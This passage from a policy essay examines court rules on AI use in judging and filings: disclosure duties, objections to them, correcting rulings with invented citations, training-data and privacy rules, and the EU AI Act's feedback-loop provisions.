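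Other people in the courtroom face stricter demands than judges. Santa Clara requires disclosure of AI-generated material in ex parte filings, which one side submits without the other's involvement. The rule makes sense because there is no opponent to catch a mistake. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that England's Civil Justice Council recommended in October 2026 that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI. Treating witnesses differently has some justification, since a statement is supposed to be the witness's own memory, while a ruling can be judged on its reasons. But a reader can't tell from those reasons which precedents a model left out.

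One objection to disclosure is that it penalizes people for being honest. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found in 13 experiments that people who admitted using AI were trusted less. In court, the effect may vary by race. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which Black participants rated judges' legitimacy and fairness higher when AI was involved than White and Hispanic participants did.

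People may also ignore a duty to disclose AI use. Canada's Federal Court requires parties to declare AI-generated content in their filings, but reportedly only a handful of nearly 28,000 filings in 2024 included a declaration. Judges might comply more often than litigants, though a judge who fears bad press has a similar incentive not to disclose.

Both objections are fairly strong if disclosure is meant to reassure the public, but they matter less if it is meant to help trace errors. Kerala's record of each use, like the automatic log that Brazil's Resolution 615 requires, helps trace errors without notifying the parties. However, only the court can see it. A researcher studying whether AI-assisted rulings cite fewer precedents, or a database company deciding which rulings to check first, would need a public marker.

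### Corrections and training data

These rules do little once a judge has signed a bad ruling. Kerala's policy requires judges to report errors in an approved tool's output so that they reach the High Court's technical staff, and Brazil requires reports of harmful incidents. Both help repair the tool, but neither sets out how a court should correct the public record.

Neals and Wingate therefore had to improvise, and both removed the faulty text from the docket without listing what was wrong with it. A short correction rule could require the court to keep the old version available and marked as withdrawn, list the false statements and the cases they concerned, and send the list to the citators and to any court where a party had cited the ruling. Nobody would have to establish whether AI was involved, and the rule would also cover ordinary human mistakes, which may make it easier to adopt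 than a rule about technology. The federal courts have struggled to write rules about AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials moving toward shelving a prominent AI rulemaking project, partly because nobody can agree on how to define AI.

The court rules that mention training data are about privacy. California's courts must forbid anyone to enter confidential information into a system whose operator can train on it. English judges should turn off a chatbot's history, which should keep their questions out of its training data. These rules protect information such as a litigant's medical records, but they don't cover published rulings, which any developer may collect for training.

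England can control bulk analysis of its judgments in a way that American courts cannot. The National Archives lets anyone read and reuse judgments but requires a separate license to analyze them computationally in bulk. That license could in principle require developers to exclude AI-drafted rulings or give them less weight. But English judges don't mark such rulings, so developers would not know which ones they are.

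English judges may use only approved tools with web access disabled. This guards the retrieval step by keeping a drafting tool from picking up invented cases from web sources such as the Reddit article about *Twigg*. The tool also can't look up citations online, so a person has to do that.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these rules to mention feedback loops. Makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also use training data that is, as far as possible, free of errors. These duties would apply directly to a court tool that learned from the judgments it had helped to write. They are a poorer fit for the usual case, in which a company trains a new model on everything published since the last one, including rulings that other companies' models drafted.
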